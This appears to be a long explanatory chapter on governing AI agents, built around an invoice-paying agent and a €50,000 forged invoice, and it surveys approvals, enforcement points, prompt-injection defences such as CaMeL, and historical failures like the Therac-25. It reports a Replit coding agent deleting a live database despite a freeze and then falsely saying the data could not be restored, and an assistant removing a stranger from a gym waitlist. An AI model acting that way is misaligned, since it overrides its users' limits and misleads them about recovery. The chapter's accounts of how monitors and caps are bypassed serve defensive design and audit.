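The €5,000 limit in the agent's prompt is a procedural control, much like a rule in a staff handbook, even though the prompt is inside the software. The model generates a request that is likely given all the text it has received, including the instruction, the email and the invoice. The request will usually stay within the limit, but no step is certain to compare the amount with €5,000, and no step blocks the request if the model gets it wrong.

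Instructions still prevent many ordinary mistakes, and they can cover matters that are hard to reduce to a fixed rule, such as the tone of an email to a supplier. If the company keeps every version of the prompt, it can show what it told the agent on a given day, though not whether the agent complied.

An agent can disregard even a clear and repeated instruction, as Jason Lemkin found in July 2025. Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which meant that the agent should change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent made unauthorised changes despite instructions that included eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register's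 *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent then wrongly told Lemkin he could not restore the data, which he later recovered.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked and violated his instructions. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates explanations of its conduct in the same way as any other text. A better explanation is that SaaStr's draft and live applications shared a single database, which the company had not realised, so an agent working on the draft could delete live data.

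Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. The company responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its recovery tools and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes do much more to protect data than a twelfth warning to the agent would have. Replit's documentation now states that the editor keeps using the development database after a customer publishes an application.

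Instructions also fail when they omit a rule that nobody thought to write. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user in Australia. It reserved classes further ahead than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The user had not explicitly approved any of this but had probably never thought to forbid it.

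### What human approvers miss

Human approval can stop a harmful action that the instructions failed to prevent, if the approver notices the problem and refuses. It also records who approved what and when. The main threat is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, describes two resulting errors. People overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or they follow a wrong recommendation. A clerk who pays a forged invoice because the agent listed it as due makes the second error.

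Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt collected the older evidence in *Automation bias: a systematic review* (2012). They searched 13,821 papers, focusing mainly on health care, and kept 74. In the comparable studies they pooled, wrong advice from a clinical system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

A later experiment on AI advice found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with a suggested rating beside each image. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

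| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was misleading. The review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because no real AI product was involved. Still, the radiologists were looking at the evidence itself, whereas people who approve an agent's requests often see only the agent's own summary.

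*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) reports that people are least likely to catch errors when a system is generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. All three conditions could easily apply to a clerk with 480 payments to approve by the end of the day.

Adding a second approver may not reduce automation bias. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of AI in recruitment, summarises flight-simulator experiments in which crews were as prone to this bias as people working alone. Making people responsible for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias, as did telling them about it and encouraging them to verify the system's output. Before adding a second approver, a company should therefore give the first one the time and means to check the agent's work.

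### How often people approve what an agent asks

Programmers who use coding agents face the same problem many times a day. Claude Code, for example, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test how carefully people review requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%)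 refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also tested the same commands on a classifier, an AI system that blocks requests it labels dangerous. The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053. A tester had caught six of those it missed, so a person checking alongside it would have raised the total to just 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on projects that were not their own, and an employee with real money at stake may be more careful. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor forecast for an accounts department. The fall in attention over a session is more likely to occur there too, because it matches older research on reliable systems and tired people. Anthropic still advises people to review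 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Whether approval makes a bad system look safe

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also concluded that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output. That official then becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

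Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the justification and the evidence.

A common reply is that approval works if requests are few, informative and possible to refuse. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task, and plans are rarer and easier to judge than single commands. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so the 39% does not show that they would catch a dangerous plan.

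Following the same reasoning, IMDA advises reserving approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and keeping requests short and clear about the risk. For the riskiest actions, the approver may have to write a justification. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. The invoice company broke this rule because it relied on a prompt to make the agent send large invoices to the finance team.

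A better arrangement would hold every payment that exceeds €5,000 or goes to a new account number. The second condition matters more, because it would also catch a forged invoice for €4,900. If this produces 210 requests a month, or about ten per working day, a clerk can spend ten minutes on each in less than two hours a day. Ten minutes is enough to call the supplier on a number from the company's own records, which provides evidence that did not come from the forger. The clerk must also be free to refuse. A clerk whose manager complains about every late payment but never about a wrong one will learn to approve whatever arrives.

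This shows that a company can design approval sensibly, but Green also asks for evidence that it works, and few companies have any. They could get some by copying Anthropic's experiment. The finance manager could slip 20 forged invoices into the queue over a few months, with payment disabled for those invoices, and count how many the clerk refuses. If the clerk refuses only three, the company knows it cannot rely on approval and should not cite it as the reason the agent is safe.

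### Changes, reviews and incidents

Change control prevents a modification from undoing earlier checks. If the vendor switches to a new model or an engineer connects another tool, the company is no longer running the agent it assessed. IMDA suggests deciding in advance which events trigger a review and matching the review to the risk. It gives refining the prompt as an example of a minor change that needs only a light review. A light review would be a mistake for the invoice agent, because its prompt contains the only payment limit and a careless edit could delete it.

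The evidence is a log that records each change, who made it, who approved it and which tests followed. Such logs most often fail because they miss changes made outside the company. A vendor's update to its model, for example, won't appear in the customer's log unless the contract requires the vendor to give notice.

Periodic reviews catch slower changes that no single event causes. The joint guidance describes a fictional organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when the agent starts work. Other agents gradually come to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to approve payments. The records look legitimate because every action comes from a trusted agent. With quarterly reviews, the organisation might have removed the unnecessary permissions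 before the attack.

A good review examines the agent's actions as well as its paperwork. At Dayos, a reviewer audits a selection of the requests that the agent handled alone. Reviews fail when the reviewer just signs last quarter's form again, so the best evidence of a real review is a change that resulted from it, such as the company withdrawing a permission.

Incident reporting helps prevent the same failure from happening twice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations test their response plans in advance and give priority to reviewing cases in which a person refused an action or a safeguard blocked it. Companies often ignore these near misses because they lost no money. Suppose that in March the agent had asked to pay an €8,000 invoice, and a clerk had happened to notice and cancelled it. The request alone would have shown that the agent did not always follow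 its €5,000 instruction. If the clerk had reported it, the company would have had a reason to cap the payment tool before losing €50,000. People stop reporting near misses when the first response is to blame whoever reported them.

### How an outsider checks a procedure

An auditor first checks a procedure's design (whether it would work if everyone followed it) and then its operation (whether people did follow it). This distinction also helps in reading a vendor's SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's report on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period.

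The auditor can often reject a design without opening any records. For example, a procedure cannot work if it gives 480 payments a day to one clerk who has other duties. If the design passes, the auditor follows one payment from the email to the bank and compares each step with the written procedure.

Approval records then show how the procedure works in practice. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. If the clerk approved 480 payments in four minutes, that is an average of half a second each. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the clerk is careless or that the agent makes few mistakes.

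To estimate how often people skip a procedure, the auditor examines a random sample. Suppose the auditor wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of payments went out without a proper check. If exactly 1% did, the chance that one randomly chosen payment is fine is 0.99, and the chance that *n* of them are all fine is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The auditor needs a sample large enough to bring this chance below 5%:

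- 0.99²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.0500, which is still very slightly above 5%
- 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495, which is below it

If an auditor checks 299 randomly chosen payments and finds no failures, that is enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, a sample of that size would have no failures less than 5% of the time. A single failure would mean the sample no longer supports the claim. To allow for one failure, the auditor would have to plan from the start to check 473 payments. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 payments without a failure.

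The calculation is valid only if the auditor, rather than the company, chooses the payments at random from a complete list and can recognise a failure. The result applies only to the period the sample covers, so the auditor needs a new sample if the model or prompt changes.

Even if a sample of 299 invoices is clean, nearly 1% of the month's 10,000 invoices, or almost 100, could still be faulty, and the losses could be serious. Random sampling is also a poor way to find a rare fraud. If one of the 10,000 invoices is forged, the sample has about a 3% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore also examine every payment to a new account number and ask for the results of any test with forged invoices.

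## Limits built into the system

Checking a random sample of payments will probably miss a single forged invoice. Software that checks every payment before money moves would catch it, if it checks for the right thing. Such software is an enforcement point, a component outside the agent that every action must pass through and that can block an action. Security engineers call it a reference monitor, and the idea is more than fifty years old.

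### Three requirements from 1972

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A study it commissioned, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), set three requirements for the component that checks each program's access to data:

- Every access must go through the component.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

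Anderson reasoned that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. The mechanism also needs to be small enough to examine, because otherwise nobody can vouch for it.

A commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635, failed on all three counts. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. The operating system couldn't serve as the checking component either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine, and testers had already broken into it several times.

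A language model fails the size requirement by a much wider margin. A rule that compares an amount with €5,000 takes only a few lines of code, which any programmer can check. In *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling agents, Besanson (2026) warns against enforcing a rule by asking another language model. Such a check is slow and unpredictable in the same way as the agent it is supposed to limit.

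Besanson also ranks the places where a company can put a rule, from weakest to strongest: the prompt, the code that directs the agent, the tool itself, and a system outside the agent's software. The invoice company could use the last of these by asking its bank to reject any payment above €5,000 from the account the agent uses, and paying larger invoices from another account. The bank's limit would hold even if someone took over the company's payment software.

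### One payment, step by step

Suppose the company rebuilds its payment system as an enforcement point. The system now applies the rule suggested earlier for human approval and holds any payment that exceeds €5,000 or goes to a new account number. The forged €50,000 invoice arrives again, and the agent again tries to pay it.

1. The agent proposes an action. Its request gives the supplier, the account number and the amount. No money has moved, and the agent has no password for the bank.
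2. The payment system establishes the agent's identity from its credentials and looks up whom it acts for, in this case the finance department.
3. The payment system applies the rule. It compares the amount with €5,000 and looks for the account number in the company's supplier register. It doesn't rely on anything the agent wrote about the invoice.
4. The payment system decides whether to allow the request, refuse it or send it to a person. This one is too large and goes to a new account, so a clerk receives it.
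5. The payment system carries out the decision. If the clerk approves, it instructs the bank. If the clerk refuses or doesn't reply in time, it sends nothing.
6. The payment system records the request, the version of the rule, the decision and the result.

Refusing by default prevents a busy office from approving payments by ignoring them. In a sample set of rules for a purchasing agent, Besanson gives managers ten minutes to approve or reject an order of €50,000 or more. If they don't respond in time, the system refuses it. An invoice can usually wait longer than ten minutes.

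The clerk should approve one exact payment, €50,000 to a particular account number, rather than "the next payment". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to compare these two kinds of approval. If a person approves the next use of a tool, the agent may use that approval for a different request, whereas approving the exact details lets the system refuse everything else.

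The rule should also give the same decision whenever it receives the same information. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an auditor can then rerun the rule on the recorded facts and confirm the result. Speed is rarely an obstacle. In the test implementation for Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), each decision took less than ten millionths of a second.

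### Giving the agent less to misuse

The easiest protection is to withhold permissions that the agent doesn't need. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means that every person or program gets only the access its task requires. The invoice agent has to read one inbox and request payments. It doesn't have to read payroll files or edit the supplier register, so it should be unable to do either. Removing a permission works even if nobody has predicted how the agent might misuse it. Tallam argues that if the agent hands part of its work to another agent, the second agent should receive less authority than the first has.

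Isolation limits what a program can reach or damage. A company might run an agent in its own small virtual machine, a simulated computer with separate files and restricted network access. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) includes this among the defences for agents. Replit applied the same principle when it separated its customers' development databases from their live ones.

A spending cap limits the loss when a bad request gets through. A daily cap on all payments would also cover a series of small ones, but it might have to be very high. If the company's invoices average €1,000, it pays about €480,000 per working day, and a cap above that figure would do little to limit fraud. A daily cap that applied only to payments to account numbers less than a month old could be much lower, for example €10,000, without holding up ordinary business.

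Separation of duties means that no single person can complete a sensitive transaction alone. Software can enforce this by comparing identities. For example, the payment system could refuse an approval from whoever added the account number to the supplier register. Two agents provide much weaker separation than two people if they run on the same model and read the same inbox, because one forged email could mislead both. The software would still accept the payment because the agents' identities differ.

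Delay gives people time to notice a mistake while they can still correct it. A company can restore a database from a backup, but a bank transfer is hard to recover, so the delay has to come before the payment. Whenever a supplier's account number changes, the company could write to the supplier at the address already on file, then wait two days before paying. Without that letter, the two days would achieve little, because nobody would be looking for a problem. Tallam lists six alternatives to simply allowing or refusing an action: deferring it, rolling it back, modifying the request, pausing the agent, reducing the agent's permissions and consulting a person.

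### Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

The limits described so far reduce the harm from a bad request. Other designs aim to prevent incoming text from causing bad requests. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent that commits to a plan before it reads anything from outsiders. It also describes a design in which one model directs the work and another reads untrusted text but has no tools.

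CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines these ideas. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model receives only the user's instruction and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make. A quarantined model reads the emails and extracts what the program needs, such as an amount. The program handles each extracted value without showing it to the planning model. Before each tool call, separate software checks where the values came from and whether the company's policies allow that use. An email can affect which of the planned steps the program takes, but cannot add one.

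Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where several agents work together, using five language models and 949 attack attempts per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when each agent used it. The remaining successes all occurred because one agent included untrusted text in its instructions to another. An extended version that sends such text through a separate channel blocked every attack. Results without CaMeL varied widely between models, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. Ilia Shumailov is an author of both this study and the original CaMeL paper, so this isn't a fully independent test.

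Agents completed substantially fewer tasks with this protection, though the drop was smaller for the strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had to finish its plan before seeing any data. If an invoice refers to a credit note in another system, an ordinary agent can look for it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for that possibility. I expect the drop to be smaller for paying invoices, which is repetitive, than for open-ended research.

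A fixed plan alone would not have prevented the €50,000 loss. The forged invoice needs no hidden instructions, because the agent's legitimate plan is to read the account number on the invoice and pay into that account. *Design Patterns* similarly notes that an attacker can still influence the output of the model that reads untrusted text. CaMeL's policy checks track where each value came from, so they could stop the payment if the company had a policy that account numbers must come from the supplier register and never from an email. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any such policies, so their figures measure only the effect of the fixed plan.

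### When a valid permission serves the wrong purpose

The forger had no access to the company's bank account, but the agent did. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to use that authority on their behalf. An ordinary access check wouldn't prevent this, because it would confirm only that the agent is allowed to pay suppliers.

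Tallam proposes limiting the agent to the permissions that everyone in the chain of delegation shares. If an employee who may spend €1,000 gives a task to an agent that may spend €5,000, the agent can spend only €1,000 on that task. This works well when the request comes from an employee, but it wouldn't help much with the forged invoice, because the forger isn't part of the chain. The agent pays invoices on the finance department's standing instructions, so it has the department's full authority whichever email it is reading.

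The company can do better by making the agent's permission to pay suppliers more specific. It could let the agent pay an invoice only if the invoice matches an approved purchase order and the money goes to the account number on file. An invented invoice would fail because it has no purchase order. A copy of a genuine invoice with a new account number might match an order, but it would fail because the number differs from the one on file.

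### What a monitor can guarantee

Even a perfect enforcement point can enforce only certain rules. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that observe a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only rules that meet three conditions:

- The rule judges each run of the program separately, because the monitor observes only the current run.
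- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right. The monitor cannot see the future, so it cannot let a violation pass in the hope of a later correction.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps, so that there is a moment at which to stop the program.

Let τ be the steps so far and σ any steps that might follow. If τ breaks the rule, then τ followed by σ must break it too. Computer scientists call rules that meet all three conditions safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some particular bad thing never happens.

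The rule that the agent never pays an account outside the supplier register is a safety property, but the rule that it eventually pays every genuine invoice is not. However long an invoice has gone unpaid, the agent might still pay it tomorrow, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Stopping the agent also wouldn't get the supplier paid. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

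A deadline makes a violation easy to recognise, but not to prevent. If the company must pay within 30 days, the violation occurs at a definite moment, but no monitor can stop time from passing. A later paper, *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes between actions that a monitor can block and those it can only observe.

Rules about secrecy raise a different problem, because a monitor cannot tell from one run whether the agent has broken them. An email reveals something about the payroll if the agent would have written a different email had the payroll been different, and one run does not show what the agent would have written. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all emails once the agent has opened the payroll file, but this also blocks harmless messages.

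A monitor that refuses everything never breaks a safety property. Dongol therefore recommends checking separately that an agent still completes its tasks. This is a problem for the view that only limits built into the system are good enough. The invoice company also needs someone to notice when a genuine supplier has gone unpaid, because a cap cannot detect this.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

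An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that are each acceptable. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. The agent may have good reasons for either action, but the two actions together could leak confidential data. Ordinary access control can't express a rule against this combination, because it checks whether the agent may send emails but not what the agent has read.

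A monitor can enforce a rule that depends on a program's earlier actions if it keeps a record of the relevant ones. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows sending. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves permanently to a state that forbids sending, so it only needs to store whether a file has been read.

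The invoice agent needs a similar memory to catch payments split to stay within a €5,000 limit. A monitor that keeps a running total for each account number can hold the second €5,000 request to the same new account, which would bring the total to €10,000.

Kaptein and colleagues describe each rule as a function, π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ), that returns the probability that an agent's proposed action would break the rule. *A* is the agent, *P* is the path it has taken so far, *s* is the proposed action and Σ is shared information about other agents. A simple limit returns only 0 or 1. Access control is the special case that ignores the path, the shared information and the details of the action.

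The shared information matters when several agents work for one organisation. A bank, for example, may have to keep its traders from learning about a client's confidential merger. If one agent reads the merger documents and exchanges work with a trading agent, each may have followed every rule that applies to it alone. Only an enforcement point with records from both agents could detect the problem.

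When several rules apply, the paper combines their results into *v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which it describes as the probability of breaking at least one rule. If two rules return 0.1 and 0.2, the combined result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. This is correct only if the two risks are independent, and they often aren't. For example, the same forged invoice would trigger both a rule about new suppliers and a rule about new account numbers. A company shouldn't treat 0.28 as a measured risk until it has compared such predictions with actual outcomes. The paper is conceptual, includes no experiments, and lists the calibration of these risks as an open problem.

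### SARC's simulated purchases

Besanson ran an experiment, though only in simulation. SARC enforces rules in four places. A gate checks an action before it starts, a monitor can interrupt it while it runs, an auditor examines the result before the agent's next step, and a router sends difficult cases to a person. The right place depends on the rule. An absolute limit belongs at the gate because checking it afterwards would be too late.

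The simulated agent placed 1,000 purchase orders in each run, with a median value of about €4,900, and earned a reward for spending as much as possible. Orders above €50,000 needed approval and first-time suppliers needed a review. The system was also supposed to slow down once spending over 24 hours reached €475,000. Besanson repeated the simulation 50 times with different random numbers and compared SARC with four simpler methods:

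- checking orders only after the agent had placed them
- filtering the agent's text, which the simulation assumed would catch a quarter of the unapproved large orders
- a fixed rule that stopped large orders
- a policy engine, meaning software that applies written rules, which covered large orders and new suppliers

The table shows the average results per 1,000 orders.

| Method | Large orders placed without approval | Orders over the spending threshold | New suppliers without review | Cases sent to a person |
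|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Text filter | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| Policy engine | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

SARC's score of zero for large orders follows almost directly from the set-up. The simulated gate detects every order above €50,000 and never fails, so no such order can go through without approval. The fixed rule and the policy engine also score zero.

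SARC's clearest advantage was that it led to 89.5% fewer orders over the spending threshold than the policy engine, because it slowed the agent down and the policy engine did not. Besanson acknowledges that a policy engine that also slowed the agent down would probably do about as well. The threshold was also unrealistic, since the agent exceeded it on about 95% of orders when nothing slowed it down.

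The simulation allows six minutes for a person to review each case sent to them, so 160 cases take 16 hours. At that rate, a company with 10,000 invoices a month would spend about 160 hours on reviews, almost as long as the 167 hours needed to look at every invoice for one minute. Much of this time comes from the assumption that 13.5% of orders go to first-time suppliers. A company that mostly buys from the same firms would have far fewer cases to review.

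Besanson then made the enforcement imperfect. When the rule missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, an average of 3.66 large orders per 1,000 went through without approval. This is close to the expected number, since the chance that a large order gets through is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145, and 14.5% of 26.8 is about 3.9.

The calculation shows that the number of remaining violations depends on both errors in the enforcement and how many opportunities there are to break the rule. If the agent attempted twice as many large orders, about twice as many would get through. The paper concludes that only the errors matter, but the test kept the number of opportunities constant, so it could not have detected their effect.

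The results are even less informative about inexact rules. Software can determine from the request alone whether an order exceeds €50,000, but to judge whether an invoice is genuine, it has to rely on signs such as a new account number. The Anthropic classifier described earlier is also an inexact rule. The simulation treats errors as random, but a check that misses 10% of ordinary mistakes might miss every invoice from a forger who has learned which signs it uses. Besanson didn't test SARC against deliberate attacks.

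Even exact rules need careful wording. The paper describes the simulated rule as applying to orders *above* €50,000, but its sample rules apply to orders of €50,000 *or more*. An invoice for exactly €50,000 would go through under the first wording but be stopped under the second.

### How an outsider checks a limit

An auditor should start with the settings of the live system, because a policy document shows only what the company intended. The auditor should check the value of the payment cap, when it last changed and who can change it, including whether the agent's own account can. The auditor should also ask the bank which accounts and programs can instruct it to pay. If the payment system is one of three, the cap may not cover payments made through the other two.

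Besanson wrote a program that compares a system's declared rules with its record of each action. It checks that every applicable rule ran, that it ran in a suitable place, that the system responded as declared, and that the record identifies who was behind the action. The program found no discrepancies in 50 simulated runs. An auditor can use it even when a vendor won't provide access to the language model. But the program relies on a record produced by the company's own system, so the auditor also needs evidence that the record is complete and unaltered. Signed records can help provide that evidence.

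Tests can show whether a limit works on each known route. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages is only as good as its definition of a message, because a system may have many ways to send one. For the invoice company, the auditor would list every route to the bank, including file uploads and the emergency payment process. With the company's permission, the auditor would request a harmless test payment of €5,001 through each route and check that the system holds it. The auditor should also switch off the enforcement point in a test environment and check that payments stop.

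Passing these tests doesn't prove that no other route exists. Anderson made this point about the teams that the military used to attack its own computers. If such a team failed to break in, a more skilled team might still succeed. A company can make the tests more convincing by reducing the number of routes, ideally to one that requires credentials only the enforcement point holds.

Formal proof can cover every case, including those no tester thought of, but only within a mathematical model of the system. Dongol wrote about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a language in which a computer checks each step. Dongol compares an agent with an otherwise identical one that never obeys untrusted text. The first agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the other agent would not also reveal. The main theorem covers agents that permanently lose certain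 tools by the time they first read untrusted text. Such an agent is secure in this sense, whatever its plan, if the lost tools include every tool that the text could cause it to misuse.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that each malicious instruction causes only one tool call and that the attacker can see the content and order of messages but not their timing. It would also be of little use to the invoice agent, which has to read an invoice before paying it and so can't give up its payment tool before reading. More importantly, the work covers only information leaks, so an agent that paid a forger €50,000 without revealing any secrets could still count as secure. An auditor who receives a proof should therefore read the statement being proved and check that the real system meets its assumptions. For a small payment component, a proof that no payment above €5,000 leaves without approval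 would be more useful than a general theorem about agents.

All of these checks may examine a different version of the software from the one that handles payments. Remote attestation addresses this by letting an outsider verify which code a distant computer has loaded. It is particularly useful when the agent vendor runs the enforcement point on its own servers. It usually works as follows:

1. As the computer starts, protected hardware calculates a hash of the code, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code.
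2. The auditor sends the computer a new random number.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that never leaves it.
4. The auditor uses the hardware maker's certificate to check the signature, then compares the hash with that of the version the auditor examined.

In remote attestation, a random number prevents the company from replaying an old answer. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a simpler check, in which the enforcement point compares the hash of each agent's definition with a registered value before the agent starts a task. This detects unexpected changes, but an outsider has to trust the company's own software to report the result. With remote attestation, the outsider relies on the hardware and its maker instead.

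Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is good, and it may not cover the settings. If the payment cap is in a separate database, the hash will be the same whether the cap is €5,000 or €5 million. The company should include the cap in what the hardware measures. Otherwise, the auditor has to read the cap in the live system and repeat the €5,001 test.

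## What radiation machines, trading systems and aircraft show

Most of the evidence so far about built-in limits on AI agents comes from simulations, laboratory tests and proofs. With older kinds of automation, investigators have studied in detail what happened in real use when a limit was missing or relied on bad information. The best-documented cases include a cancer-treatment machine, a stock-trading system and an airliner. These cases show how each kind of control fails and who had to answer for the failure, but not how often each kind succeeds, because they are famous for having gone badly.

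### The Therac-25 and the blown fuses

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and government files.

The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a filter evened out the X-rays that came off it. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the machine fired the strong beam without the target and filter in its path, the patient received an enormous dose.

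An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that stopped the machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of it reused from its older machines.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She quickly corrected the letter and started the treatment. But the software had already treated her entries as complete. It moved the turntable to the position for electrons, kept the beam settings for X-rays, and apparently never checked that the two matched. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Simulations later suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the accident. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the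 same correction for another patient, who also died.

Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, then wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same fault. When a new class of students began using the machine, its fuses tended to blow, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem would disappear for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the same software error. On the Therac-20, however, the protective circuits kept the beam off, so Leveson and Turner call the error there "just a nuisance".

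The same error killed patients on a machine that relied on software but only blew fuses on a machine with an independent limit. Accidents rarely allow such a close comparison, and this one is strong evidence for structural controls, at least where engineers can define the dangerous state exactly.

The circuits also hid the fault, working so well that nobody realised how much the software depended on them. The Therac-20's safe record was evidence about the software and circuits together, and showed little about how the software would behave alone.

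A company could easily make this mistake with an agent. If the invoice agent worked under a €5,000 cap for a year without a loss, someone might propose removing the cap. The company should first count how many payments the cap blocked. Even one block would show that the agent had broken its instructions and that the cap had stopped the payment. The blown fuses in Chicago were a similar record of blocked errors, but for a long time nobody knew what they meant.

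### How the operators and the maker explained the burns

The Therac-25's operators were supposed to notice when something went wrong, but they had little information. In Tyler, the screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and wrongly showed that the patient had received too little radiation, because the overdose had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did, and the machine fired again while the patient was trying to get up. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

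Such messages were routine. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that a therapist at another clinic saw about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one overdose testified that her training had led her to believe it was virtually impossible to overdose a patient. A log of her keystrokes would have recorded only her command to continue.

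AECL repeatedly offered explanations that left out the software. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. They changed the design and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Yet AECL also told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause.

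People trusted that number and were misled. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that December, hospital staff considered many explanations and even X-rayed her heating pad. Their physicist later wrote that they had ruled out a malfunction because of AECL's claim. AECL also told the hospital that neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the damage. After the first Tyler accident, AECL staff suggested an electrical problem and said they knew of no other overdoses. The British Post Office was similarly confident in its Horizon accounting software while it prosecuted the people who ran its branches.

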